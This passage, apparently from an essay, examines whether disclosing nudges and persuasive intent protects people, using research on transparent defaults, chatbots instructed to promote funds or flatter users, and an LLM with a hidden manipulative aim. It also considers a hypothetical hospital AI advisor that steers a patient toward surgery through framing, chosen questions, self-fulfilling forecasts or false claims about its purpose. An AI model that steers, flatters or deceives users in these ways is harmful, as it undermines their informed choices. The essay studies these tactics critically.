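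### Nudges that people know about

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, telling people about a nudge should make it much less effective. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of this question, covering 23 publications, 117 effects and 15,855 participants. The studies compared a nudge alone with the same nudge plus a message about it.

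The messages did not weaken the nudges. On average, people who read one followed the nudge slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.23). This effect is small by the usual convention, though Bruns and colleagues call it medium-sized. The messages had no clear effect on what people thought of the nudge or of whoever set it up.

The increase may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias gave averages slightly below zero, while a third gave 0.40. The average was only 0.04 in preregistered studies. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well.

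We can be more confident that disclosure leaves much of a default's influence in place. Under the least favourable correction, disclosure could plausibly reduce the effect by as much as 0.27. The average default effect in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues was 0.68, so more than half would remain even then.

Whether the same is true of wording is less clear, because 103 of the 117 effects came from defaults. Nine of the effects on behaviour came from nudges that changed the information people received, which is closer to Ana's case. Their average was −0.06, with a plausible range of −0.19 to 0.06. Only two of the 117 effects came from experiments outside a laboratory or online survey. Both concerned food, and disclosure made almost no difference to either.

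### Being told and being aware

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews much of the same research and agrees that nudges usually still work when disclosed. But he points out that researchers have mostly studied the effect of telling people about a nudge, without checking whether people were aware of it. In several experiments, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure.

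People may also notice a nudge that nobody has disclosed. In one experiment, 71 percent of students spotted a default without help. In two others, about a third of participants noticed that an option was preselected, and pointing it out raised this only to almost 60 percent. People who are told about a nudge and people who aren't may therefore know nearly the same things, which would help explain why they make nearly the same choices. But in a few studies that checked awareness, people who understood the nudge seemed to behave much like the rest.

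A disclosure can itself influence people. Participants in one study read that if they went along with the default, "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". This wording is not neutral, especially for people who rely on researchers to approve their work and pay them. When one team tested its disclosure message separately, the message appeared to change behaviour more than the default did. Bruns and colleagues likewise suspect that requests for help explain some of the largest effects in their data.

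An AI advisor could take advantage of this by telling Ana that it is mentioning the effect of wording because it wants her to make the right decision. She may then trust it more and follow its advice more closely. In the message model, a message with a disclosure added is another message, and a good enough predictor can also foresee what she will choose after reading it.

The stakes in this research are also low, since participants usually decided whether to answer a few more survey questions or give away small sums. Among the experiments on defaults with real consequences, Michaelsen found only one in which disclosure clearly weakened the default, with the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus falling from 62 to 50 percent. Ana has much more reason to think about a warning than someone with 50 cents to give away. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends largely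 on whether the nudge favors a choice people want to make, but few experiments have tested this.

### Why a warning may not help

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at an American university. Sometimes a sign said that it came with whipped cream unless people asked otherwise, and sometimes that it came without. In some cases a second sign explained the default and its intended effect. Without the explanation, everyone took the cream when it was the default, compared with 6 percent when it wasn't. With the explanation, the figures were 90 percent and 2 percent.

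Other participants imagined renting a flat and choosing from a list of 14 upgrades. On average they kept 8.8 upgrades when the landlord included them by default and added 4.5 when he didn't. Telling people how the default would affect them did not narrow this gap.

But disclosing what the landlord wanted did affect their choices. People took 4.9 luxury upgrades instead of 6.1 when they read that he wanted tenants to choose them. They did this whether or not the upgrades were the default, so they resisted the landlord's wishes without correcting for the effect of the default. Ana might likewise become warier of surgery if she learns that the hospital wants her to have it, but still be just as sensitive to how the figures are worded.

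Steffel and colleagues argue that people keep the default because they think first of reasons for keeping it, and only afterwards of reasons for the alternative. Knowing that a default influences you does not tell you which reasons you have failed to consider. In another experiment, they asked some participants to note down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item before choosing. Everyone also received the disclosure. The results were as follows:

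| | Upgrades included | Upgrades not included | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 8.46 | 4.07 | 4.39 |
| Disclosure and noting reasons | 7.65 | 5.27 | 2.38 |

Noting reasons therefore removed nearly half of the default effect. Only 280 of the participants, out of about 680, were in the groups that noted reasons, perhaps because others gave up on the writing. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. This is less of a problem in a later experiment, where everyone wrote reasons, half before choosing and half afterwards. The gap was 1.97 upgrades for those who wrote first and 3.49 for those who chose first.

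When Steffel and colleagues made people wait at least a minute and think before choosing, the default still affected them just as much. Taking her time may therefore do little for Ana unless she uses it to think about both treatments. She could write down why she might prefer surgery and why she might prefer radiation. But many of her reasons will come from what the advisor has told her, which was not a problem for the people choosing kitchen fittings.

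### Disclosing a financial interest

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they know somebody stands to gain from their choice. Investors first decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

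However the index performed, the first fund was better for anyone who paid in 66 units or less per period, and the second was better for everyone else. The researchers could therefore identify the better choice without knowing how much risk each investor would accept. This is an advantage over Ana's case, where nobody can say which treatment is the mistake.

Some investors chose without advice. Others talked to a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random. In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. The table gives the percentage who chose the better fund:

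| Advice | Chatbot promoted the better fund | Chatbot promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0 | 35.2 |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest did not noticeably reduce either effect.

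The disclosure was rather weak, though. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it. They could not tell whether the chatbot was recommending that fund, so they could only trust it less in general. Labelling the chatbot as the bank's may also have made it seem more expert, which would offset some of the suspicion. The data are also consistent with a modest benefit, since the label and disclosure together could have reduced the harm from bad advice by up to about 9 points.

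A fuller disclosure might do better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people outright that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence. An advisor that knows Ana well also has more ways to persuade her than one reading out a fee schedule. If it gives her five good reasons for surgery, knowing about the hospital's profit doesn't make any of them false.

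### Warning people about flattery

Models can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and approve of their actions even when the users are wrong. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies changed how people judged conflicts with others and what they intended to do about them.

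*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning removes that influence. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no warning. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's added that this can harm people's relationships and well-being.

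Identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective, and say they were less likely to use it again. But the warnings left people about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people partly through those feelings.

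These results are weaker evidence of no effect than the title implies. The researchers had decided in advance to call an improvement negligible only if the data ruled out a gain of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For the shorter sycophancy warning, the plausible range went up to 0.19 for people's belief that they were right and 0.17 for their willingness to make amends. Nobody in the experiment talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot, so we also can't tell how much influence there was to remove.

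A general warning about sycophancy is hard to use even for people who believe it. If a chatbot tells someone she was right to leave her sister off the guest list, she can't tell whether it is flattering her or she really was right. She might lower her confidence a little, but the warning doesn't indicate by how much she should.

### Pointing out each tactic

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more specific kind of disclosure, with better results. In the study, 488 people in the United States sought advice from a model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that had a hidden harmful aim. When someone asked about managing money, for example, it tried to lead them to risky decisions. About half of the participants had help from an interface called DISARM.

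After the model's third reply, DISARM interrupted the chat to show a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small label under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden aim it served. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

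People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. People using DISARM also thought the advice was more biased and the model less ethical, and were less inclined to follow the advice. Their confidence in their answers rose about as much as everyone else's.

This is the strongest evidence here that disclosure can protect people, but the interface relied on information that a real one would probably lack. The model planned each tactic before writing its reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A company that wanted to hide its tactics would be unlikely to supply the plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on a set of 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them.

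The participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, as in the experiments Michaelsen criticises. People who have just read repeated warnings that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it changed their minds. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs and intentions on rating scales, and nobody had to act on the advice.

The model in this experiment always had a harmful aim, so we don't know whether DISARM helped people reject the bad parts of the advice or led them to discount everything the model said. If Ana saw a label under every encouraging sentence, she might ignore a good reason for surgery along with the bad ones. If you learn that an advisor is steering you toward gambling your savings, you have a good reason to reject its advice, but learning that it is steering you toward one of two reasonable treatments is much less help in deciding what to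 do.

### Announcing the forecast

Suppose the advisor goes further and tells Ana how likely she is to choose surgery. Hearing the forecast may change her choice, so a forecast that was correct while the advisor kept it private can become wrong once she knows it. Let p be the probability of surgery that the advisor announces, and let g(p) be the actual probability after she hears the announcement. An announced forecast is accurate only if

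p = g(p).

If Ana dislikes being predictable, she might become less likely to choose surgery the more confidently the advisor predicts it. Suppose that g(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p. If the advisor announces 0 percent, her actual chance of choosing surgery is 80 percent, and if it announces 100 percent, her chance is 40 percent. To find an accurate announcement, we solve

p = 0.8 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.57.

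Suppose her chance of choosing surgery would be 70 percent if the advisor didn't disclose its forecast. Announcing 70 percent would lower her chance to 52 percent, making the forecast wrong. Announcing 57 percent would be accurate, but only because the announcement itself would lower her chance from 70 to 57 percent.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in separate work, showed that a published prediction about people can in principle be correct even if they react to it. Their proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

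With a single probability, the actual probability g(p) can't be below an announcement of 0 percent or above an announcement of 100 percent. If g(p) has no sudden jumps as p changes, it must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 100 percent.

A small change in a prediction can reverse a person's choice. Suppose Ana is so contrary that she will choose radiation if the advisor puts the chance that she'll choose surgery above 50 percent, and surgery otherwise. If it announces 60 percent, the true probability is zero, and if it announces 40 percent, the true probability is 100 percent. No announcement would be accurate. The advisor could still predict her choice perfectly if it didn't tell her the prediction.

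Later work reaches different answers about whether predictions announced to a whole society can be accurate. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* argues that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect what happens, but by a more recent standard of accuracy. Neither result shows that hearing an accurate prediction is harmless.

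### Several accurate forecasts

Ana might instead take the forecast as a hint about which treatment suits her. The more likely the advisor says surgery is, the more likely she becomes to choose it. Suppose that g(p) = 3p² − 2p³. An accurate announcement then has to satisfy

p = 3p² − 2p³, or p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0.

The solutions to this are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the advisor announces that she certainly won't choose surgery, she won't. If it announces that she certainly will, she will. If it announces 50 percent, her chance is 50 percent. All three forecasts would be accurate, so a duty to tell the truth doesn't determine which one the advisor should announce. The advisor's choice of forecast therefore determines how likely she is to have the operation.

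The advisor might look for a neutral rule for choosing which forecast to announce. Suppose again that its private forecast is a 70 percent chance that Ana has surgery. One rule would be to announce the closest forecast that would still be accurate after she heard it, which is 50 percent. Another would be to start from 70 percent and keep correcting the number, before telling Ana anything, until it no longer changes. Announcing 70 percent would make her chance 78 percent, announcing 78 percent would make it 88 percent, and the corrections would end at 100 percent. Both rules look reasonable and neither refers to surgery, but Ana has a 50 percent chance of having the operation under the first and is certain to have it under the second.

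Rewarding the advisor for accuracy makes this worse. A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by stating what they believe, provided their forecast can't affect the outcome. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast probability of surgery and the outcome, counting surgery as 1 and radiation as 0. When the announcement affects Ana in the way just described, announcing 50 percent brings a penalty of 0.25 whichever treatment she chooses, while announcing 0 or 100 percent brings no penalty because she does what the advisor predicted.

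An advisor rewarded in this way would therefore have an incentive to make her choice predictable, but no reason to prefer surgery or radiation. Removing the hospital's bonus for operations would not eliminate this incentive, because it comes from the reward for accuracy.

The same rule can also reward an inaccurate forecast. For the contrary Ana, whose response is 0.8 − 0.4p, the announcement with the lowest expected penalty is about 56 percent, which makes her actual chance about 58 percent. The error is small here, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually doesn't match what the forecaster believes will happen after making it.

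*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) likewise finds, in two models of how forecasts affect events, that fining forecasters whenever someone discovers a misreport does not make honest reporting their best strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues find that when there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, designers can write a scoring rule that makes the forecaster's best report as close to accurate as they like. But they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so it would not work if Ana were also considering regular scans.

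The advisor can avoid much of this difficulty by disclosing a different prediction. It could tell her that she would probably have chosen surgery after seeing only the survival figures, and radiation after seeing only the mortality figures. These forecasts are about what she would have done without the disclosure, so hearing them can't make them false. She also learns from them that her decision may depend on the wording, which she couldn't learn from the probability of surgery alone. She could then ask for both sets of figures and think about why they affect her differently. But she would have to trust these forecasts, because she can no longer find out how she would have reacted to either set alone.

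### What Ana can do with the information

Disclosure can help Ana decide how to get advice even if it leaves her as sensitive to the wording as before. If she knows about the hospital's profits, she can ask an advisor that doesn't work for the hospital. If she knows that the order or wording of the figures matters, she can ask a nurse to explain them again. These steps can change her decision without her having to undo the effect of a message she has already read.

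A false disclosure gives a patient grounds for complaint. If a hospital's AI advisor says it chose its survival figures for clarity when it was instructed to fill the operating theatres, it has deceived her about its purpose, even though the figures are true. She may be unable to discover this herself, but a regulator could compare the advisor's statement with its instructions, which would be impossible if the advisor had said nothing about its purpose.

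An advisor that honestly discloses its influence can still be open to objection. If manipulation is hidden influence, an advisor that tells a patient it chose its figures to get her to have surgery may no longer be manipulating her. But the figures may still determine her treatment, and the hospital may have no right to choose it. Her continuing the conversation might count as accepting the influence, but that argument would be stronger if people could reliably correct for influences they know about, or if she had another advisor to turn to.

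The hospital may benefit from being open. Steffel and colleagues had an imaginary landlord explain in advance how his default would affect tenants. People thought him more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again, even when he admitted that he wanted a tax break, and the default worked as well as it did without the explanation. A predictive advisor could disclose its interest only to patients it predicts will choose surgery anyway. To prevent this, the hospital would have to make the same disclosure to every patient, whatever the advisor predicts they will do after reading it.

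## Whether asking people to choose actively removes the influence

If a default influences people even after they know about it, a clinic could remove the default. Suppose the clinic has booked Ana an operation, which she will have unless she objects. It could cancel the booking and ask her to make an active choice by ticking "surgery" or "radiation" on a form.

But the advisor's messages would influence her as much as before, since her response to the figures never depended on a default.

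Whoever writes the form also has to decide whether to list regular scans as a third option and which treatment to put first. Koralus points out that asking people which option they reject tends to give different results from asking which they accept, even when the options are the same and everyone has to answer. The clinic must also decide when to ask, and Ana may feel differently on the afternoon of her diagnosis than a week later.

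### A compulsory pension form

Requiring people to choose can still have a large effect, as a change at one large American financial company unintentionally showed. Until November 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. It then switched to telephone enrolment, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

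*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of new employees at one company. Those hired in the first seven months of 1997 had to return a form saying whether they would join the retirement savings plan, while those hired in the same months of 1998 did not. After three months, 69 percent of those who had to choose had joined, compared with 41 percent of those who could put it off. The gap fell to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

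The form seems mainly to have brought forward a decision that most people would have reached anyway. Employees who had to choose picked, on average, about the same savings rate that similar colleagues under the telephone system reached after 30 months at the company. Their rates also varied less once the researchers adjusted for pay, age, sex and marital status, so the deadline does not seem to have made people choose at random. But less variation could also mean that they considered their own circumstances less.

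This was not quite a pure active choice. About 5 percent of employees never returned the form, and the company treated them as having declined, although it did not publicise this. Anyone who declined also had to wait until January for another chance, which might have hurried people into joining. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the wait were the whole explanation, the telephone group would have caught up within a year.

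The company made other changes along with the telephone system, such as letting employees borrow from their savings. These changes probably made the plan more attractive, so the form's true effect may be larger than the 28-point gap suggests. The researchers could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone line.

The timing of the question mattered here because people tend to put off joining a savings plan. Someone who joins two years late can make up some of the difference by saving more, but Ana can't undo an operation. If the day she has to answer affects her choice, she may be unable to reverse it.

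### Browser choice screens

A much larger test began on 7 March 2024, when the EU's Digital Markets Act started requiring phones to ask people which web browser they wanted. Until then, most people had used the browser that came with the phone. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, tracked daily use of Firefox, a rival browser, in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. They used the trend outside the EU to estimate what would have happened without the law.

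From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use in the EU was 113 percent higher than this estimate on iPhones, but only 12 percent higher on Android phones. This is probably mainly because far more iPhone users saw the question. Apple asked anyone who opened its Safari browser on a phone with updated software. Google mostly asked people setting up a new or reset phone, and only if its Chrome browser was the default.

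The researchers did not have a count of how many people saw the question. They roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33 to 68 percent among Android users who saw it, based on survey data on how often people replace their phones and figures on which phone brands they own.

The screens also differed in design. Apple's original version had a "Not Now" button that kept Safari as the default. A later version removed the button, made people scroll through the whole list, and gave a newly downloaded browser Safari's place in the row of apps at the bottom of the screen. On Android phones, Chrome usually kept its place there even when people picked another browser.

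On iPhones, the estimated increase in Firefox use grew from 64 percent in the eleventh month to 98 percent in the thirteenth. Apple's stricter screen may have contributed, but the researchers can't separate the effects of individual features. The percentages exaggerate the gap between the platforms, because Firefox had several times as many users on Android as on iPhones.

Both companies offered up to 12 browsers and eventually listed them all in random order. Random order prevents any browser from always coming first, but each person still sees one of them first. On iPhones, only the most popular browsers could make the list.

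The data came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and employs two of the researchers. The data don't cover other browsers. The study shows that asking people to choose led more of them to use Firefox, but it doesn't show whether they ended up with the browser that suited them best.

### Feeling free to choose

Removing a default doesn't necessarily produce a result halfway between those of opposite defaults. In the organ donation experiment described earlier, people with no default agreed almost as often as those who had to opt out. But Akesson and colleagues cite work by the economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth in which a compulsory yes-or-no question produced no more donor registrations than an ordinary opt-in question.

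*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies. A few of them tested the default the designer favoured, the default the designer opposed, and no default. In those studies, results with no default tended to be closer to results under the opposed default. This may be because people keep habits they formed under earlier defaults. In a few studies, a default continued to affect people's choices after the researchers had removed it. If Ana's clinic has always booked operations automatically, she may think of surgery as the normal treatment even when the form has no default.

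Three online experiments, with 2,083 people in total, compared all three formats and also asked participants how autonomous they felt. In two of them, people imagined furnishing a flat and could pay a little more for environmentally friendly versions of ten appliances. In the third, they could donate a real 20-cent bonus to hurricane relief or keep it. The autonomy scores are averages on a nine-point scale:

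| | Opt in | No default | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: green appliances | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Experiment 1: felt autonomy | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Experiment 2: green appliances | 4.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Experiment 2: felt autonomy | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Experiment 3: donated the bonus | 26% | 36% | 44% |
| Experiment 3: felt autonomy | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The opt-out default changed what people chose, but they felt no less autonomous than people who had to choose for themselves. They were also slightly more satisfied with their choices. But they were slightly more likely to think the format threatened their freedom to choose, mainly in the experiment with real money.

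These ratings can't show whether the default left people's autonomy intact. Each person saw only one format, so nobody could compare their choice with the one they would have made in another format. If Ana reads the survival figures and chooses surgery, she may feel entirely in control, and she would feel the same if she had read the mortality figures and chosen radiation. The researchers suggest that people may tend to see themselves as the source of their actions unless they have strong evidence otherwise.

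In the appliance experiments, they also excluded participants who could not say afterwards how the choice had worked. In the first experiment, this removed many more people from the opt-out group than from the others. The results therefore leave out many of the people who had not noticed the default, whose autonomy is most in doubt.

One could reply that people are the best judges of their own autonomy. In the donation experiment, some participants with the opt-out default read an explanation of the format's likely effect and showed that they understood it, yet they still felt highly autonomous. Many of them may have approved of the cause, in which case the default led them to do something they had good reason to do.

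But the ratings can also fall when people learn more. Across that experiment, people who received the explanation rated their autonomy slightly lower than those who did not (7.84 compared with 7.99). Knowing about an influence may make people feel less in control while giving them a better chance to do something about it, so it would be odd to conclude from these ratings that hiding the explanation protects their autonomy.

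### People who would rather delegate

Some people don't want to choose. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring Choice is a Form of Paternalism*, argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway overrides their wishes, often on the ground that choosing is good for them. He points out that some people pay others considerable sums to choose for them, which is itself a choice.

As a compromise, he suggests *simplified active choosing*, which asks people to choose but lets them take a default if they prefer. This respects people who want to delegate, but somebody still has to set the default.

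In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), Sunstein sees a strong case for a default when a decision is complex and unfamiliar, because people who have to choose may make serious mistakes. He finds active choice more attractive when people understand the decision well and their situations differ. Carroll and colleagues likewise favour compulsory choice when people procrastinate and want very different things, but prefer defaults when people know too little to choose well. They think employees can reasonably choose how much to save, but probably need a default for how to invest their savings.

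Ana's decision fits both descriptions. Cancer treatment is complex and unfamiliar to her, but she knows better than anyone how much she dreads the weeks of recovery. She might therefore want help with the medical facts while keeping the final decision, or she might want her doctor to make it for her.

If the patient wants to delegate the decision, the advisor doesn't need to steer her. Once she has said "you choose", it can name a treatment and give its reasons, without looking for figures that would get her to pick that treatment herself. If she hasn't delegated the decision, other patients' wish to delegate doesn't give the advisor permission to decide for her.

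### Choosing how to receive advice

A patient can also keep the decision but say how she wants others to influence it. In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* (2023), the philosopher Scott Gelfand suggests that doctors explain early on how nudging works and ask patients whether they want it. Someone who trusts her doctor's judgement might say yes. If she says no, the doctor should try to avoid nudging her.

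Gelfand argues in *The Meta-Nudge* (2016) that doctors can avoid many nudges that others call unavoidable. For those that remain, he proposes a *meta-nudge*, in which the doctor tells the patient about the influence. For example, the doctor could say that hearing success rates makes people more likely to agree to an operation. He admits that nobody has tested this, and that it might do nothing or push patients the other way.

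He doesn't think the doctor has to disclose the meta-nudge as well, because it only aims to return patients to the decision they would have made without the original nudge. But Ana may have no such decision to return to. Without the advisor, she would choose surgery only because she had read survival figures in a brochure.

Gelfand has also proposed a more specific question in response to the *nocebo effect*, in which learning about a side effect makes a patient more likely to suffer it. In one trial of beta blockers, which can cause impotence, 3 percent of patients who knew neither the drug's name nor the side effect became impotent, compared with 31 percent of those who knew both. Telling patients everything may therefore harm some of them.

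Gelfand suggests asking patients at the start of an appointment to place themselves on a scale from zero ("I want to know everything") to ten ("unless the harm is great, I don't want to know anything"). The doctor would usually withhold side effects if there is only one good treatment or the patient has already decided, and disclose them if the patient still has several viable options, as Ana does. The patient's answer can override this practice.

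If Ana chose zero, the advisor could not give her only survival figures or only mortality figures. Choosing ten would protect her from worry but could increase the advisor's control, because the advisor would have to decide what to leave out.

### The question about the question

The advisor must also choose how to word its question about what Ana wants to know. In *The Nocebo Effect and Informed Consent* (2020), Gelfand notes that developing the scale would take much research, since some wordings would cause more anxiety than others. He adds that patients might answer more honestly if someone other than their doctor asked. The advisor could ask Ana how she wants the question worded, but it would have to choose the wording of that request too, and so on.

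This regress doesn't have to preserve the influence at full strength. In the earlier example with probabilities, an advisor that chose Ana's figures could change her chance of surgery by 50 points. Suppose it must instead ask which figures she wants and follow her answer. If rewording this question can change the chance that she asks for survival figures by 20 points, it can change her chance of surgery by only

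0.2 × 50 = 10 points.

If she also has a say in how the advisor words that question, and is just as sensitive to how it asks her about the wording, the remaining influence is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. In general, let *s* be the share of the influence that passes through each question. After *n* questions, the advisor can change her chance of surgery by

50 × *s*ⁿ points.

When *s* is less than 1, the influence shrinks with every question. If Ana always asks for whichever figures seem recommended in the question, *s* is 1, and adding questions does not reduce the influence.

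The formula also assumes that a question affects Ana's treatment only through her answer. Being asked "Do you want to know how many people die?" may frighten her away from surgery even if she then asks for survival figures. Some of the advisor's influence would then come from the question itself, and asking more questions like it could increase that influence.

Asking Ana limits the advisor's influence only if the advisor has to ask every time and do what she says. If it can skip the question and send her the survival figures, it has as much control as before, because it can still choose which set of figures she sees.

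Accurate forecasts about individuals create a further problem. An *s* of 0.2 could mean that each patient is slightly sensitive to the wording, or that 20 in every 100 always follow it while the rest ignore it. In the second case, another question of the same kind might reduce those 20 to four. The average influence across the group would shrink, but the advisor would still fully control those four patients and could identify them. An advisor that can try thousands of wordings may also find one that works on somebody who ignored all the usual ones.

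In practice, few people would put up with more than one or two such questions, but one may be enough. If Ana asks for both sets of figures no matter how the advisor words the question, the advisor can no longer determine her treatment by choosing which set to show her. It may still predict her choice, and it may influence her in other ways, such as by how much it says about recovery.

### Advice by questions

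An advisor could also ask Ana about the decision itself and leave the conclusion to her. Koralus wants AI agents to work like good philosophy tutors. Such a tutor makes sure a student has considered the main questions and views on a subject, but doesn't try to win the student over. The student may not even be able to tell what the tutor thinks.

Koralus argues that a view can be your own even if somebody else's question led you to it, provided the question helps you towards *erotetic equilibrium*, where considering further appropriate questions would not change your judgement. ("Erotetic" means to do with questions.) He contrasts this with a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular nearby. They may order it for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they stopped to think.

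As this example shows, questions can also be used to manipulate people. Koralus therefore wants the agent to aim to help people reach judgements they would still hold after further questions.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, describes a similar tool, a coach that lets the user do most of the talking and asks a question or pushes back when it guesses this will help. The coach would build a psychological map of the user and could, with permission, watch their emotional reactions on video. Another tool, a "guardian angel", would step in with gentle questions or warnings when someone is about to do something they may regret, such as sending an angry email. Forethought warns that closely related tools, which it calls "fallen angels", could constrain or manipulate people's choices.

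An advisor that can predict which question would help a person most might also be able to predict which choice each question leads to. Suppose Ana is choosing between radiation and surgery for cancer. Asking how she would cope with the weeks of recovery leads her to radiation, while asking how she would feel if the cancer came back leads her to surgery. A good advisor might ask either question, but a predictive one could steer her toward surgery just by asking the second, without stating an opinion or giving her any figures.

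In one respect, this influence is harder to resist than a recommendation. If the advisor tells Ana to have surgery, she can ask why or get a second opinion. When it only asks a question, she has no recommendation to reject and may feel she reached the conclusion on her own. Forethought wants its guardian angel to aim for what people will endorse later, but that aim gives the advisor no reason to prefer one question to the other if Ana would be equally happy with either treatment a year from now.

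The advisor could ask both questions. If Ana then chooses radiation whichever question comes first, the advisor can no longer change her treatment by choosing between the questions or changing their order. In the experiment on flat upgrades, noting reasons for both versions of an item before choosing nearly halved the default effect, which is some indirect evidence that asking both questions would help. But those participants came up with their own reasons, without an advisor that could predict which question would affect them most.

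Somebody must also decide which questions belong on the list. Koralus accepts that nobody can settle this completely, because any inquiry into which questions are appropriate must take some limits for granted. Scientists don't have to rule out that an evil demon is deceiving them, and people enjoying dinner with friends don't have to ask whether they would have more fun at another table. He thinks communities of inquirers gradually learn which questions matter, and he wants users to own their agents and choose which communities' questions to draw on.

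For Ana, cancer doctors and former patients might write the list of questions, so that the advisor couldn't invent a question just because it leads to surgery. Who writes the list matters little if she would reach the same decision with any of several reasonable lists. But if former surgery patients and former radiation patients would write lists that lead her to different treatments, whoever chooses the list is also choosing her treatment.

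The advisor could also control when the questions end. Suppose Ana's preference changes each time she considers a new question. An advisor that wants her to have surgery could wait until she favours it and then say that she seems to have made up her mind. Requiring the advisor to cover the whole list and let Ana decide when she has finished could prevent this. Further questions won't change her treatment if her preference has settled by then, but if it keeps changing, her treatment depends on which question comes last, and adding more questions won't remove the influence.

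## How reliance grows when advice is repeated

One message can determine Ana's treatment only if her choice depends on it. But people return to advisors that have helped them. Suppose Ana keeps consulting hers after her treatment, about what to eat, when to go back to work and what to tell her family. At first she checks its advice, but after a few months she mostly doesn't. The advisor may then direct much of what she does, even without clever wording.

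Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process mathematically for AI systems that can only give advice. Some researchers have considered such systems safe because people are free to ignore them. Oberman replies that people are free to ignore the advice in a single exchange, but may not be after many. For example, a driver asks an app for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she follows the app turn by turn and couldn't find the way herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the app.

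### The model

Let ε be her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, she does what the message directs with probability ε, and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Her reliance then changes as follows:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A message can only change the part of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so η is multiplied by 1 − ε. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, reliance goes from zero to 1 percent after one message, 1.99 percent after two and about 50 percent after 69. If reliance also fades and the advisor's effort stays constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), which is 50 percent when η and δ are equal.

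Growing reliance also makes a person easier to predict. Suppose Ana faces a choice between two options, and the advisor has no idea which she would pick unaided. If she follows its advice half the time and otherwise decides for herself, the advisor can predict that she will do what it says and be right in 75 percent of cases, because half of her own decisions will match the advice by chance. Current models predict individuals poorly, but an advisor could come to predict its most reliant users well without learning anything else about them.

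### Why an advisor might build reliance

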